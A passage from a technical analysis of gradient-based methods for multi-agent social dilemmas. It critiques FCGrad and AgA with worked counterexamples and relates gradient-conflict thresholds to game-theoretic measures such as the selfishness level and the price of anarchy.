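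Recurring conflicts may also be too rare to close the gap. Suppose step t has size 1/t and conflicts occur only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. There are infinitely many conflicts, but the sizes of those steps add up to only 2. The proof treats this sum as infinite, which would require more frequent conflicts.

The first theorem holds only to first order. When an update's inner product with the protected return's gradient is zero, that return has zero slope along the update, but it can still curve downwards. Suppose an agent's return is x + y and the group's is 3 − x² − y². At x = 1 and y = 0, their gradients are (1, 1) and (−2, 0), which conflict. The agent's return of 1 is below the group's return of 2, so FCGrad moves along the projected individual gradient, (0, 1). After a step of size η, the agent's return is 1 + η and the group's is 2 − η². The group's return falls at every step size,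 although at η = 0.01 it falls by only 0.0001 while the agent's rises by 0.01.

A more serious problem is that all the agents learn at once. Kim and Sycara write that the collective objective and every individual objective improve if all agents use FCGrad. To first order, this is correct for the collective objective, because no agent's update has a negative inner product with its collective gradient.

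An agent's individual return can still fall, because it also depends on the other agents' updates. In the cleaning example, the poorer agent's update lowers its partner's return by 12.8 per unit of step size, and the partner's own update may not offset the loss.

The two claims can contradict each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the second player starts with a return of 4.4. If no player's return could fall and both had to end up equal, both would finish with at least 4.4. The highest possible average is 3, so the two can become equal only if the second player's return falls.

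The Adam optimiser weakens the guarantee further, because it rescales each parameter's step and mixes in earlier gradients. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) point out that either effect can turn a conflict-free direction into a conflicting one (*Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*). With steady gradients, Adam turns the update (0.8, 1.6) into a step along (1, 1), which lowers the agent's own return. It turns (−1.6, 3.2) into a step along (−1, 1), which lowers the group's return.

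Hattler and colleagues drop any entry of Adam's step whose sign differs from that of the corresponding entry in the conflict-free direction. On three physics equations, this reduced error by 19% to 28% compared with an uncorrected method. It would change nothing in the cleaning example, because the signs already match.

### Experiments in three unequal games

Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad in their own unequal versions of Coins, Cleanup and Harvest. In Unfair Coins, a new coin is green with probability 15/16 and red with probability 1/16. Cleanup and Harvest each have four agents with fixed starting places. In Cleanup, two agents start near the waste and two near the orchard, and in Harvest, two start near the apples and two farther away. Kim and Sycara set the weight β to 0.5 in Unfair Coins, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest, and averaged the results over four random seeds.

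The experiments compare FCGrad with six baselines, all built on independent PPO. One baseline follows only the collective gradient, and another follows only the individual gradient. Inequity aversion lowers an agent's reward when it earns more or less than the others. The weighted sum uses the same β as FCGrad but ignores conflicts. The remaining two are PCGrad and AgA, a method based on the curvature of the collective return.

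In Unfair Coins, making the agents' returns equal lowers their total return. If each agent takes only coins of its own colour, then out of 16 coins the green agent earns 15 and the red agent 1, for a total of 16. For equal returns, the red agent has to take some green coins, each of which gives it 1 and the green agent −2. If the agents collect every coin, their returns are equal when the red agent takes 3.5 of the 15 green coins. Each agent then earns 4.5, for a total of 9.

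FCGrad's agents ended with nearly identical returns, and its worst-off agent did better than the worst-off agent under any baseline. Training on the collective gradient strongly favoured the green agent, while training on the individual gradient favoured the red one because the rules penalise the green agent more heavily. If both agents ignore colour and take half the coins each, the green agent earns 8 and loses 15 in penalties, while the red agent earns 8 and loses 1.

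Kim and Sycara report that in Cleanup, FCGrad had about the same mean return as training on the collective gradient, but the highest geometric mean and minimum return. Under the collective gradient, one agent monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned. Agents trained on individual rewards or with inequity aversion failed to learn. In Harvest, FCGrad had the highest mean, geometric mean and minimum return.

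Kim and Sycara also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. For N agents, this is the sum of the absolute differences between the returns of all ordered pairs of agents, divided by 2N times the total return. A value of 0 means equal returns. If no return is negative, the maximum is 0.5 for two agents and 0.75 for four.

| Method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective gradient only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
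| Individual gradient only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum, no projection | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad has the lowest inequality in Unfair Coins and Cleanup. In Harvest, inequity aversion has slightly lower inequality, but its agents learned little, so their returns were similarly low. PCGrad also scores higher than FCGrad in Harvest on Jain's index, another measure of equality, at 0.965 against 0.959. The inequality value of 0.509 for individual training in Unfair Coins is above the maximum for two agents, which is possible only if some returns were negative.

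### How much of the gain comes from projection?

The weighted sum is FCGrad without the handling of conflicts, so it is the natural comparison for judging projection. In Cleanup, its Gini coefficient was 0.266, compared with 0.223 for FCGrad and 0.469 for PCGrad. Projection alone therefore cannot explain FCGrad's result there, because PCGrad also projects and did much worse than the weighted sum, which does not. PCGrad may have done worse because it weights the two gradients equally when they agree, while FCGrad and the weighted sum gave the collective gradient a weight of 0.7.

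The comparison is cleaner in Unfair Coins, because all three methods weight the gradients equally when there is no conflict. With two agents, the richer agent's share of the total is the Gini coefficient plus 0.5. That share was about 54.8% with the weighted sum, 53.9% with PCGrad and 51.0% with FCGrad. Most of the improvement came with FCGrad's rule of favouring the lower objective, and little with projection alone. The differences are small and come from four seeds, and the table has no error bars.

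Without a record of the cosines, it is also unclear how many FCGrad updates took the conflict branch and projected a gradient. If sampling noise made most of the measured cosines positive, as it can when both gradients come from the same batch, FCGrad would have behaved much like the weighted sum.

Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad's update is always a reweighted sum of the original gradients, so projection is a way of choosing weights. In the cleaning example, the update equals 1.3 g_ind + 2.2 g_col. A fixed weight can also improve both objectives in this example, since the weighted sum (1 − β) g_ind + β g_col does so whenever β is between 0.55 and 0.77. The collective objective gets worse at β = 0.5, and the individual objective gets worse at β = 0.8.

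Weighting the two gradients to equal length always improves both objectives unless the cosine is −1, because the sum of two equally long vectors points halfway between them. At a cosine of −1, a weighted sum can still change the policy when projection cannot. In the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma, the weighted sum has slope 3β − 2, so both players learn to cooperate when β is 0.7 and to defect when β is 0.5.

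A fixed β cannot adjust as the gradients change during training, though research on multi-task learning suggests that this matters less than one might expect. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several other specialised methods with the plain sum of the losses on three image datasets and on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Once they added standard techniques such as regularisation and reward normalisation, no method consistently outperformed the plain sum. They attribute PCGrad's earlier lead on Meta-World partly to baselines without normalised rewards. With 50 tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. FCGrad adds much less computation because it needs only two gradients per agent.

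Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained translation models on two language pairs at a time, using fixed weights from 10% to 90%. For PCGrad and each of the other methods they tested, some fixed weight could match the training results. In most runs, the weights implied by these methods hardly changed during training. They also found that tuning the learning rate on a coarse grid of three values caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. A few seeds are therefore not enough to establish a small advantage over baselines that were tuned less. Kim and Sycara gave the weighted sum the same β values as FCGrad and do not report tuning it separately.

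*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) found that weights that perform well tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in length. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) notes that finding good weights takes more computation as the number of tasks grows. This favors automatic methods when there are 40 tasks, but an agent with two objectives has only one weight to tune, and FCGrad needs that weight too.

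In the closest test to FCGrad's setting, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train one policy on 50 Meta-World tasks (*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*). PCGrad succeeded in 59.7% of attempts and ordinary PPO in 63.3%, and their 95% intervals overlapped. FAMO, which adjusts the tasks' weights during training without projecting, reached 74.5%. PCGrad's result on the 50 tasks does not support the paper's claim that resolving gradient conflict consistently improves performance.

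In Meta-World, the conflicts appeared in the critic but not in the policy. FCGrad adjusts only the policy's gradients, although its two critics share part of a network and could interfere with each other. The lack of policy conflict in Meta-World is only weak evidence that social dilemmas would lack it too, because the rules of those games set the rewards against each other.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical argument for specialised methods in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They prove that fixed task weights can fail to reach some of the best trade-offs, particularly those that balance all the tasks. Their proof covers small linear networks with too few hidden units to fit every task. They also trained such networks to predict the torques of three robot joints. Across 100,000 random choices of task weights, the solutions tended to perform well on only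 one or two tasks. MGDA, which looks for a direction that improves all tasks at once, found balanced solutions that none of these weights had reached.

The result is relevant to FCGrad, which aims for balance, but it doesn't transfer directly. Hu and colleagues did not test PCGrad, and their condition for fixed weights to reach every best trade-off always holds when there are only two tasks. Each FCGrad agent combines two objectives, although fairness in a group of four agents concerns all four returns.

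Kim and Sycara's baselines don't isolate the effect of projection. The weighted sum lacks both projection and the rule that favours the lower objective, so its shortfall against FCGrad could come from either. A baseline without projection could keep the rule by having each agent put more weight on its own gradient when it earns less than average and more on the collective gradient when it earns more. If these agents earned as much as FCGrad's and shared rewards as evenly, that would suggest FCGrad's advantage comes from the fairness rule.

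## Can following the curvature of the collective return bring the two objectives into line?

Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines the individual and collective gradients at every update without checking whether they conflict. It also uses the curvature of the collective return, which is how the collective gradient changes as the parameters change. The aim is to bring the agents to parameters that are good for the group and keep them there. AgA did very well in its own paper's experiments but much less well in Kim and Sycara's.

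### Fixed points and two earlier corrections

AgA builds on the theory of differentiable games, which *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) developed for neural networks that train against or alongside each other. Each player controls some of the parameters and has a loss, its negative return, that depends smoothly on everyone's parameters. It updates its own parameters by gradient descent on that loss. The simultaneous gradient ξ is the vector that joins all the players' gradients, each taken with respect to that player's own parameters. A fixed point is a setting of the parameters at which ξ is zero.

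Whether learners stay near a fixed point depends on J, the matrix of derivatives of ξ. AgA takes its definition of stability from *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019). A fixed point is stable if J is invertible and uᵀJu ≥ 0 for every direction u, and unstable if uᵀJu < 0 for every nonzero u. Very small steps never move players further from a stable point and always move them away from an unstable one. If all players have the same loss, J is the Hessian, the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, so stable points are local minima and unstable points are local maxima.

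When players have different losses, they can circle a stable point forever. If one player controls x and has loss xy, and the other controls y and has loss −xy, then ξ = (y, −x), which is always perpendicular to the direction of the fixed point at the origin. With any finite step size, the players spiral slowly outwards.

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, proposed consensus optimisation, which replaces ξ with ξ + λJᵀξ. Jᵀξ is the gradient of ½‖ξ‖², so stepping against it shrinks the players' gradients. In the circling game Jᵀξ equals (x, y), and stepping against it leads straight to the origin. But gradients also shrink near the worst points. Balduzzi and colleagues give both players the loss −(κ/2)(x² + y²), which is highest at the origin, and consensus optimisation converges there if λ is above 1/κ. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018)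 adds that the method can introduce spurious points of attraction.

Balduzzi and colleagues' correction, symplectic gradient adjustment, splits J into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A, and replaces ξ with ξ + λAᵀξ. The antisymmetric part makes players circle. It is zero when all players have the same loss, so in that case the update is ordinary gradient descent.

### AgA's update and the sign of λ

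Both corrections look for fixed points of the individual losses. AgA looks for stable fixed points of the collective loss, which are its local minima. Let ξ_c be the gradient of the collective loss over all agents' parameters, and H_c its Hessian. The agents step against

ξ̃ = ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_c ξ_c)

The last term is a consensus correction applied to the collective loss. Since that loss is a single function, this is the very case in which Balduzzi and colleagues found that consensus optimisation can go wrong. AgA therefore chooses the sign of λ at each update, and the researcher chooses only its size. The sign is that of the product

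⟨ξ_c, H_c ξ_c⟩ · (⟨ξ, H_c ξ_c⟩ + ‖H_c ξ_c‖²)

The first factor is positive near a minimum of the collective loss and negative near a maximum. The second factor is positive if the adjustment points broadly along H_c ξ_c. The whole group shares one sign, so the other agents' gradients can change the sign of an agent's own gradient.

A corollary in Li and colleagues' paper states that, with this choice, the angle between ξ̃ and H_c ξ_c is no larger than the angle between ξ_c and H_c ξ_c near a stable fixed point of the collective loss, and no smaller near an unstable one. H_c ξ_c is the gradient of ½‖ξ_c‖², so the corollary does not cover the angle between the individual and collective gradients. It also gives no guarantee away from fixed points or near saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others.

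The corollary can fail even near stable points. Its proof adapts the argument for symplectic adjustment, where the correction is perpendicular to ξ, so a small λ leaves the update's length unchanged. AgA's correction is generally not perpendicular to ξ_c, and the proof ignores the resulting change in length.

In a small example game, player 1 controls x and has loss ½y² − y, while player 2 controls y and has loss ½x² + y. The collective loss is ½(x² + y²), which is lowest at the origin, but player 2 can always reduce its own loss by lowering y. At x = 0.01 and y = 0, both ξ_c and H_c ξ_c are (0.01, 0), so the angle between them is zero. The individual gradients are ξ = (0, 1), and the rule makes λ positive. With λ = 0.1, the update is (0.011, 0.1), which is 84 degrees away from H_c ξ_c.

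The proof also covers only small changes in λ from zero, whereas Li and colleagues use λ = 100 in their larger experiments. With λ = 100 and a step size of 0.001, the next step in this game takes y from 0 to −0.1 and multiplies the collective loss by about 100. The rule then makes λ negative, and the following step takes y back to about −0.01, against player 2's own gradient. Through the sign of λ, the rule adds the individual gradient when it leads towards the collective optimum and subtracts it when it leads away. The players stay near the optimum but keep jumping around it, because player 2's gradient does not shrink as they approach.

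AgA adds a separate vector, ξ, which is usually not zero at the collective optimum. Consensus optimisation avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient by a matrix. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the fixed points do not change if this matrix is invertible. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) describes symplectic adjustment in the same way.

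Li and colleagues object that earlier corrections may work against players' individual interests. Balduzzi and colleagues had acknowledged this and accepted it if it helped training converge. AgA may also work against those interests whenever λ is negative.

### What the curvature term costs

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a small policy with 5,772 parameters would need about 33 million entries. AgA uses only the Hessian-vector product H_c ξ_c. To get it, the program computes ξ_c by backpropagation, then differentiates half its squared length. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

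In the two-player public goods game, an AgA step took 0.74 milliseconds, 2.74 times as long as a step of selfish learning. But over 50 runs AgA needed a total of 1,389 steps, compared with 3,252 for purely collective learning and 4,272 for selfish learning. Li and colleagues call AgA the most efficient method on this basis, though collective learning took less total time, 910 milliseconds compared with 1,035 for AgA.

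Sampling also distorts the curvature term. Mescheder and colleagues note that the squared length of a gradient estimated from a small batch is too large on average, by an amount inversely proportional to the batch size. If the cosine between an estimate and the true gradient is 0.24, as in the long HalfCheetah episodes, the estimate's squared length is about 17 times the true value. The curvature term then mostly pushes the agents towards policies whose gradient estimates vary less, such as nearly deterministic ones, whether or not these are good for the group.

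In Cleanup and Harvest, Li and colleagues obtain the curvature by differentiating PPO's loss twice. At the current policy, that loss has the same gradient as the return, up to sign, but generally not the same curvature. The loss treats the sampled states and the other agents' actions as fixed, so its second derivatives omit how one agent's learning changes the value of another's actions. That interaction is a large part of the problem in Cleanup, because cleaning is worth more to the group when others are free to pick the apples.

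### Full contributions with the conflict still in place

In the public goods game, AgA reached an average total payoff of 2.90 ± 0.02 out of a possible 3, compared with 2.81 ± 0.03 for the collective gradient alone (95% confidence intervals over 50 runs). Consensus and symplectic adjustment, which optimize the individual losses, both reached 2.31, about the same as selfish learning.

AgA may raise the total more than collective learning does because its sign rule can make it subtract the selfish gradients instead of adding them. If the contributions were themselves the parameters, a player's own payoff and the total would be linear, with slopes of −0.25 and 0.5. The curvature would then be zero, and AgA would reduce to the collective gradient. But if each contribution is an S-shaped function of one parameter, the rule makes λ negative almost everywhere. With λ = −1, which has the magnitude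 used in this experiment, AgA subtracts the selfish slope, and the players move towards full contribution at a rate of about 0.75 instead of 0.5. Collective learning heads for the same outcome but gets less far within the 100-step limit.

If this explanation is right, AgA succeeded by overriding the individual objective. Either way, it did not bring the two gradients into agreement, because the cosine between them is −1 at every point of this game. AgA changes the path training takes, but not the individual or collective gradient at any given parameters.

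### Cleanup, Harvest and a selfish StarCraft team

The larger experiments used three random seeds each. Cleanup and Harvest had five agents, which could fire a beam at one another. Firing it reduced an agent's own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hit by 50. In Cleanup, AgA reached a total reward of 105.15, about 56% more than the next best method, which mixes group welfare into each agent's reward. In Harvest, AgA's total was 33.55 higher than that of the next best method, which adjusts each agent's reward according to how much the others earn.

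For the third game, Li and colleagues altered a StarCraft battle in which ten units fight a larger army. Each unit was rewarded only for damage it dealt and was penalized if it died. The team includes a medivac, which heals others and has no weapon, so its own reward could never be positive. AgA won 92.64% of battles, which the paper reports as 23.61 percent above the next best method. In all three games, performance improved less late in training when the researchers fixed the sign of λ, so the sign rule seems useful in practice despite the gap in its proof.

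These comparisons change several things at once. The selfish agents had separate policy networks, while the agents trained with AgA and the other methods shared one. AgA's collective loss in Cleanup and Harvest also included a term for equality. For each agent i, the objective was

r_i − α(1 − arctan(Σ_{j≠i} r_j / r_i))

where r_i is the agent's reward and α is a constant. With five agents, equal shares add about 1.63α to the group's total, while one agent taking everything adds 1.28α. Li and colleagues give this formula for AgA and consensus adjustment but not for the purely collective learner, so AgA's lead over collective learning in these two games may come partly from a different objective. They also chose λ = 100 after trying 0.1, 1, 100 and 1,000 in the same games, which favours AgA if the other methods received less tuning.

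### Why did AgA do worse a year later?

Kim and Sycara used AgA as a baseline for FCGrad and found that it struggled to learn in Cleanup. In Harvest, it did better than methods that rely mainly on individual rewards but worse than FCGrad. The two teams' versions of these games and of AgA differ in many ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Kim and Sycara |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 4 |
| Collective objective | Total reward with an equality term | Average return |
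| Starting places | No built-in advantage reported | Fixed, some closer to the apples |
| Policy networks under AgA | One shared by all agents | One per agent |
| Size of λ | 100, the best of four values | Not reported |
| Seeds | 3 | 4 |

Differences in where agents start and whether they share a network probably explain much of the difference in equality between the two studies. If agents share one policy and start in random positions, they have equal expected returns by symmetry, whatever the learning method. Fixed positions and separate networks remove this symmetry. In Harvest, AgA's Gini coefficient was 0.018 in Li and colleagues' experiments and 0.123 in Kim and Sycara's, but the selfish agents' coefficient differed by about the same amount, at 0.027 and 0.136, so most of the gap seems to come from the setup.

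The scale of the collective objective might explain why AgA struggled to learn at all in Cleanup, which unequal starting places don't explain. Replacing the total of four agents' returns with their average divides ξ_c by 4 and H_c ξ_c by 16, but leaves ξ unchanged. At the same λ, AgA then gives much more weight to the individual gradients, and agents that follow those alone fail in Cleanup. This explanation would not apply if the code rescales the advantages before computing gradients, as many PPO programs do. A value of λ that suits one version of the game could still be wrong for another, since multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the curvature term 100 times larger and the other two terms only 10 times larger.

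The printed formulas also differ. Kim and Sycara use gradients of returns but add the curvature term, as Li and colleagues do with gradients of losses. Switching from losses to returns reverses the signs of ξ and ξ_c but leaves H_c ξ_c unchanged, so a version for returns should subtract the curvature term. Near a collective optimum, the printed formula would make agents subtract their individual gradients wherever the curvature term outweighs the individual one, whereas AgA adds them there. If the code works with losses, as PPO programs usually do, the formula is correct and this explanation does not apply.

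Running AgA in Kim and Sycara's Cleanup with several values of λ, once with a shared network and once with separate networks, would show which of these differences matters most. Recording the cosine similarity in the same runs would show whether AgA ever leads agents to policies where their individual gradients align with the collective gradient. Neither team measured this.

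## How much reward sharing removes the conflict, and what do other measures of misaligned incentives show?

A designer can also reduce conflict by giving each agent a share of the others' rewards. The gradients show how large that share must be to remove the conflict at a given point in training. Game theorists have developed similar measures for a game as a whole, and in simple games researchers can check the two against each other.

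### The smallest weight that stops the harm

Suppose an agent trains on 1 − β times its own reward plus β times the group's average reward. Expected gradients are linear in the reward, so its expected update is the same weighted sum that FCGrad uses when there is no conflict:

g_β = (1 − β) g_ind + β g_col

To first order, a small step along g_β does not harm the group if its inner product with g_col is zero or positive:

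(1 − β) ⟨g_ind, g_col⟩ + β ‖g_col‖² ≥ 0

When the gradients conflict, let k = −cos(g_ind, g_col) × ‖g_ind‖ / ‖g_col‖. Dividing the condition by ‖g_col‖² turns it into β ≥ (1 − β)k, so the smallest sufficient weight is

β = k / (1 + k)

For the cleaning-and-picking gradients, (−4, 2) and (2, 1), k is 1.2 and β is about 0.55. At this weight the group's return does not change to first order, and at higher weights it rises. If every agent's weight is above its own threshold, the group's return rises even when all agents learn at once.

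β depends on the relative lengths of the two gradients as well as their cosine. In the example, the cosine is −0.6 and the individual gradient is twice as long as the collective one. At the same cosine, β would be 0.375 if the gradients were equally long and 0.86 if the individual gradient were ten times as long. With that longer gradient, even a cosine of −0.1 requires a β of 0.5, so a conflict that is weak by cosine can need more reward sharing than a strong one. PPO implementations that rescale the two advantages separately also change the gradient lengths, and therefore the β an agent needs.

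An agent can reach the threshold without learning to cooperate. At β = 0.55, the blended gradient in the example is about (−0.73, 1.45), so the agent still cleans less, but its extra picking makes up for the group's loss. It starts to clean more only when β exceeds 0.67.

### Measures of a whole game

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which at least one outcome with the highest total payoff is also a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. Calculating it requires knowing the payoff functions and those outcomes. For N players, adding α times the total is equivalent to blending with β = αN/(1 + αN).

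In the reward exchange proposed by Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In terms of the weight β, s = 1 − β(N − 1)/N. Their symmetrical self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is the best choice for every player, whatever the others do.

Their general self-interest level allows unequal transfers. It is the largest minimum share of their own rewards that players can keep under a transfer scheme that makes cooperation the best choice for everyone. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. Players can keep 60% of their rewards under equal exchange, but 75% if each gives only to the player whose actions affect them. A linear program finds the best scheme, but it requires the payoff for every combination of actions, and the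 number of combinations doubles with each added player.

The definition assumes that one more cooperator always raises the total. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which the total is highest when two of three players cooperate. Equal exchange treats the players alike, so it cannot make defection the best choice for one and cooperation the best choice for the others. Unequal transfers can do this once the players agree on who will defect, but at least one player can then keep no more than 3/11 of its reward. Cleanup has a similar problem, since a group earns nothing if everyone cleans and nobody picks.

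The price of anarchy measures the loss from selfish play rather than the sharing needed to prevent it. For games with positive payoffs, it is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. A value of 1 means selfish play loses nothing. Computing it requires finding both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium, which is intractable for games in general.

### Where the measures agree

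For the public goods game with n players and a multiplier c, Apt and Schäfer derive a selfishness level of (1 − c/n)/(c − 1). With two players and a multiplier of 1.5, this is 0.5, which corresponds to β = 0.5. Calculating β from the gradients gives the same value. The slope of the player's own payoff is −0.25 and the slope of the average payoff is 0.25, so k is 1 and β is 0.5.

A player with β = 0.5 keeps 75% of its reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a matching public goods example, in which players contribute everything only if each keeps less than c/n of its reward. At exactly 75%, a player is indifferent.

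The agreement is exact for two reasons. First, the slopes are the same whatever the players contribute, so the ratio of private gain to group loss is the same for a small step as for a complete withdrawal. Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor, and they derive the selfishness level from the largest appeal factor among profitable departures from a best outcome. With one parameter, k/N is this ratio for a small step. Second, contributing is the only behaviour in the game, so no other behaviour can offset it.

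The two thresholds differ in the cleaning example, which has constant slopes but two behaviours. An agent that gives up a unit of cleaning gains 4 and lowers the pair's total by 4, so the appeal factor is 1. This corresponds to β = 0.67, the weight at which the agent starts to clean more. The gradient threshold is lower, at 0.55, because picking offsets part of the harm.

In matrix games the slopes can also vary with q, the partner's probability of cooperating. The table applies the definitions to the games discussed earlier, using the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone cooperator gets 0. The price of anarchy covers only equilibria in which no player randomises.

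| Game | Selfishness level | Largest share kept | Gradient threshold β | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 everywhere | 1.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 at q = 0, rising to 0.80 at q = 1 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 at q = 0, falling to 0 at q = ½ | 4 |
| Chicken | 1 | 0.67 | 0 up to q = ½, rising to 0.67 at q = 1 | 1.2 |

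In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But two learners that start out defecting have a conflict, and removing it takes a weight of up to 0.67. The self-interest level accounts for this because it requires cooperation to be the best choice against any partner. In all four games, it corresponds to the highest gradient threshold that a learner can encounter.

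An intermediate weight can leave learners halfway between defecting and cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 0.6, the blended slope is 0.5 − q, where q is the partner's probability of cooperating. Two players that start with the same probability of cooperating therefore settle at 0.5. They learn to cooperate while their partner mostly defects, but stop once cooperation becomes common. A single measurement early in training would have made a weight of 0.4 look sufficient to remove the conflict.

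The price of anarchy can rise while the amount of sharing required falls. Raising the public goods multiplier from 1.5 to 1.9 raises the price of anarchy to 1.9, because selfish players forgo more, but lowers the selfishness level to about 0.06. The related price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any positive selfishness level and any price of stability above 1, some game has both.

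### When no amount of sharing reaches the optimum

Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is infinite in a simple Tragedy of the Commons. Each player i takes a fraction xᵢ of a resource and receives xᵢ(1 − t), where t is the total taken. The total payoff is highest at t = ½, where its slope is zero. If one player then takes slightly more, that player's gain is proportional to the extra amount, but the group's loss is proportional to the square of that amount. The appeal factor therefore grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks. The gradient threshold likewise approaches 1 as the group nears the optimum.

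The level can be infinite even when selfish play causes only a modest loss. With two players and equal shares, players who blend with weight β stop at t = (2 − β)/(3 − β), where t is the fraction of the resource they take. Selfish players (β = 0) take two thirds of the resource and get 89% of the best total. At β = 0.5, they take 60% and get 96%. For learning agents, it is more useful to ask how much sharing brings the group close to its best return.

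The required amount also depends on how the group's welfare is measured. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) replaces the total payoff with the sum of the players' log payoffs, which penalises very unequal outcomes. Suppose every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above is higher by 1, so that all the logarithms exist. For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, each player must then count its partner's log payoff at least 29% as much as its own, compared with 67% for ordinary payoffs. The threshold is lower because a lone defector leaves its partner with very little, and the logarithm gives that loss more weight.

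### From payoffs to trained agents

Cleanup and Harvest have no small payoff table, so researchers have to estimate these measures by training agents. One method is the Schelling diagram, which plots an agent's average return from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. Guo and colleagues took their cooperators from agents trained on a common reward and their defectors from agents trained on individual rewards, then averaged over 30 episodes. In the open-map version of Harvest, a single defector severely reduced the others' returns. In a version that divides the apples between two rooms, it took more than one defector to do this.

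In a two-player matrix game, the gap between the two lines is the player's own slope when the partner is certain to defect or certain to cooperate. In a larger game, the diagram compares two finished behaviours, so it shows whether an agent would gain by switching from one to the other, but not whether each small step between them would increase its reward.

Willis and colleagues (2025) estimate the self-interest level by training selfish agents, then making them share more of their rewards in stages. The agents use PPO with separate networks. The estimate is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while the group's return is not statistically worse than the best one found. In a seven-agent game, the mean return was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%.

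Group size also affected the selfish stage in Harvest. All five training runs kept the apples growing with two to four agents, but groups of five to seven ate all the apples, because each agent bears a smaller part of the later loss as the group grows.

Guo and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test on all nine of their games. They varied how much an agent gains when another agent earns a reward, as a fraction of what it gains from earning the same reward itself. The fraction is 0 for individual rewards and 1 for a common reward. The last column gives the smallest fraction that reached at least 95% of the best return.

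| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Smallest sufficient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Harvest, closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Harvest, partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
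| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 |

The result for Coins fits the payoffs. An agent that keeps a share s of its reward and takes a coin of the wrong colour gains s but bears 2(1 − s) of its partner's loss. These cancel when s is two thirds, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.5. At a ratio of 0.25, the agent still gains from taking the coin, and the return was only 93. At 0.5 it gains nothing, and the return was 162, perhaps because the agents could spend the time collecting coins of their own colour.

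The Cleanup results show that the test also reflects how easily agents learn. A common reward leaves no conflict of interest, yet the agents did far better at a ratio of 0.5 than with a common reward. Guo and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to work out which of an agent's actions earned a reward that everyone receives. Even at a ratio of 0.25, the agents did better than with the common reward, so that ratio would have passed a test that used the common reward as its standard. The standard deviations were large, at 340 for a ratio of 0.5 and 410 for 0.75.

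### A price of anarchy for one learning step

*D3C* makes the price of anarchy usable during training by restricting it to the short line between the agents' current strategies and their next ones. If f_i is agent i's loss, which must be positive, and Δt is a small step size, then to first order this local price is at most the largest value over all agents of

1 + Δt · max(0, d/dt log f_i + ‖∇f_i‖² / (μ̄ f_i))

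Here ∇f_i is the gradient of agent i's loss with respect to its own strategy, and μ̄ is a constant the researcher chooses. Agent i's own gradient step lowers its loss at the rate ‖∇f_i‖². If μ̄ is 1, adding this amount back leaves only the rate at which the other agents' steps raise agent i's loss, relative to the size of that loss.

The bound is therefore closely related to the effect-on-others gradient e, but it measures how the other agents' steps affect an agent, while e measures how that agent's step affects the others. An agent that harms every other agent without being harmed itself would have a negative cosine between g_ind and e but a low bound.

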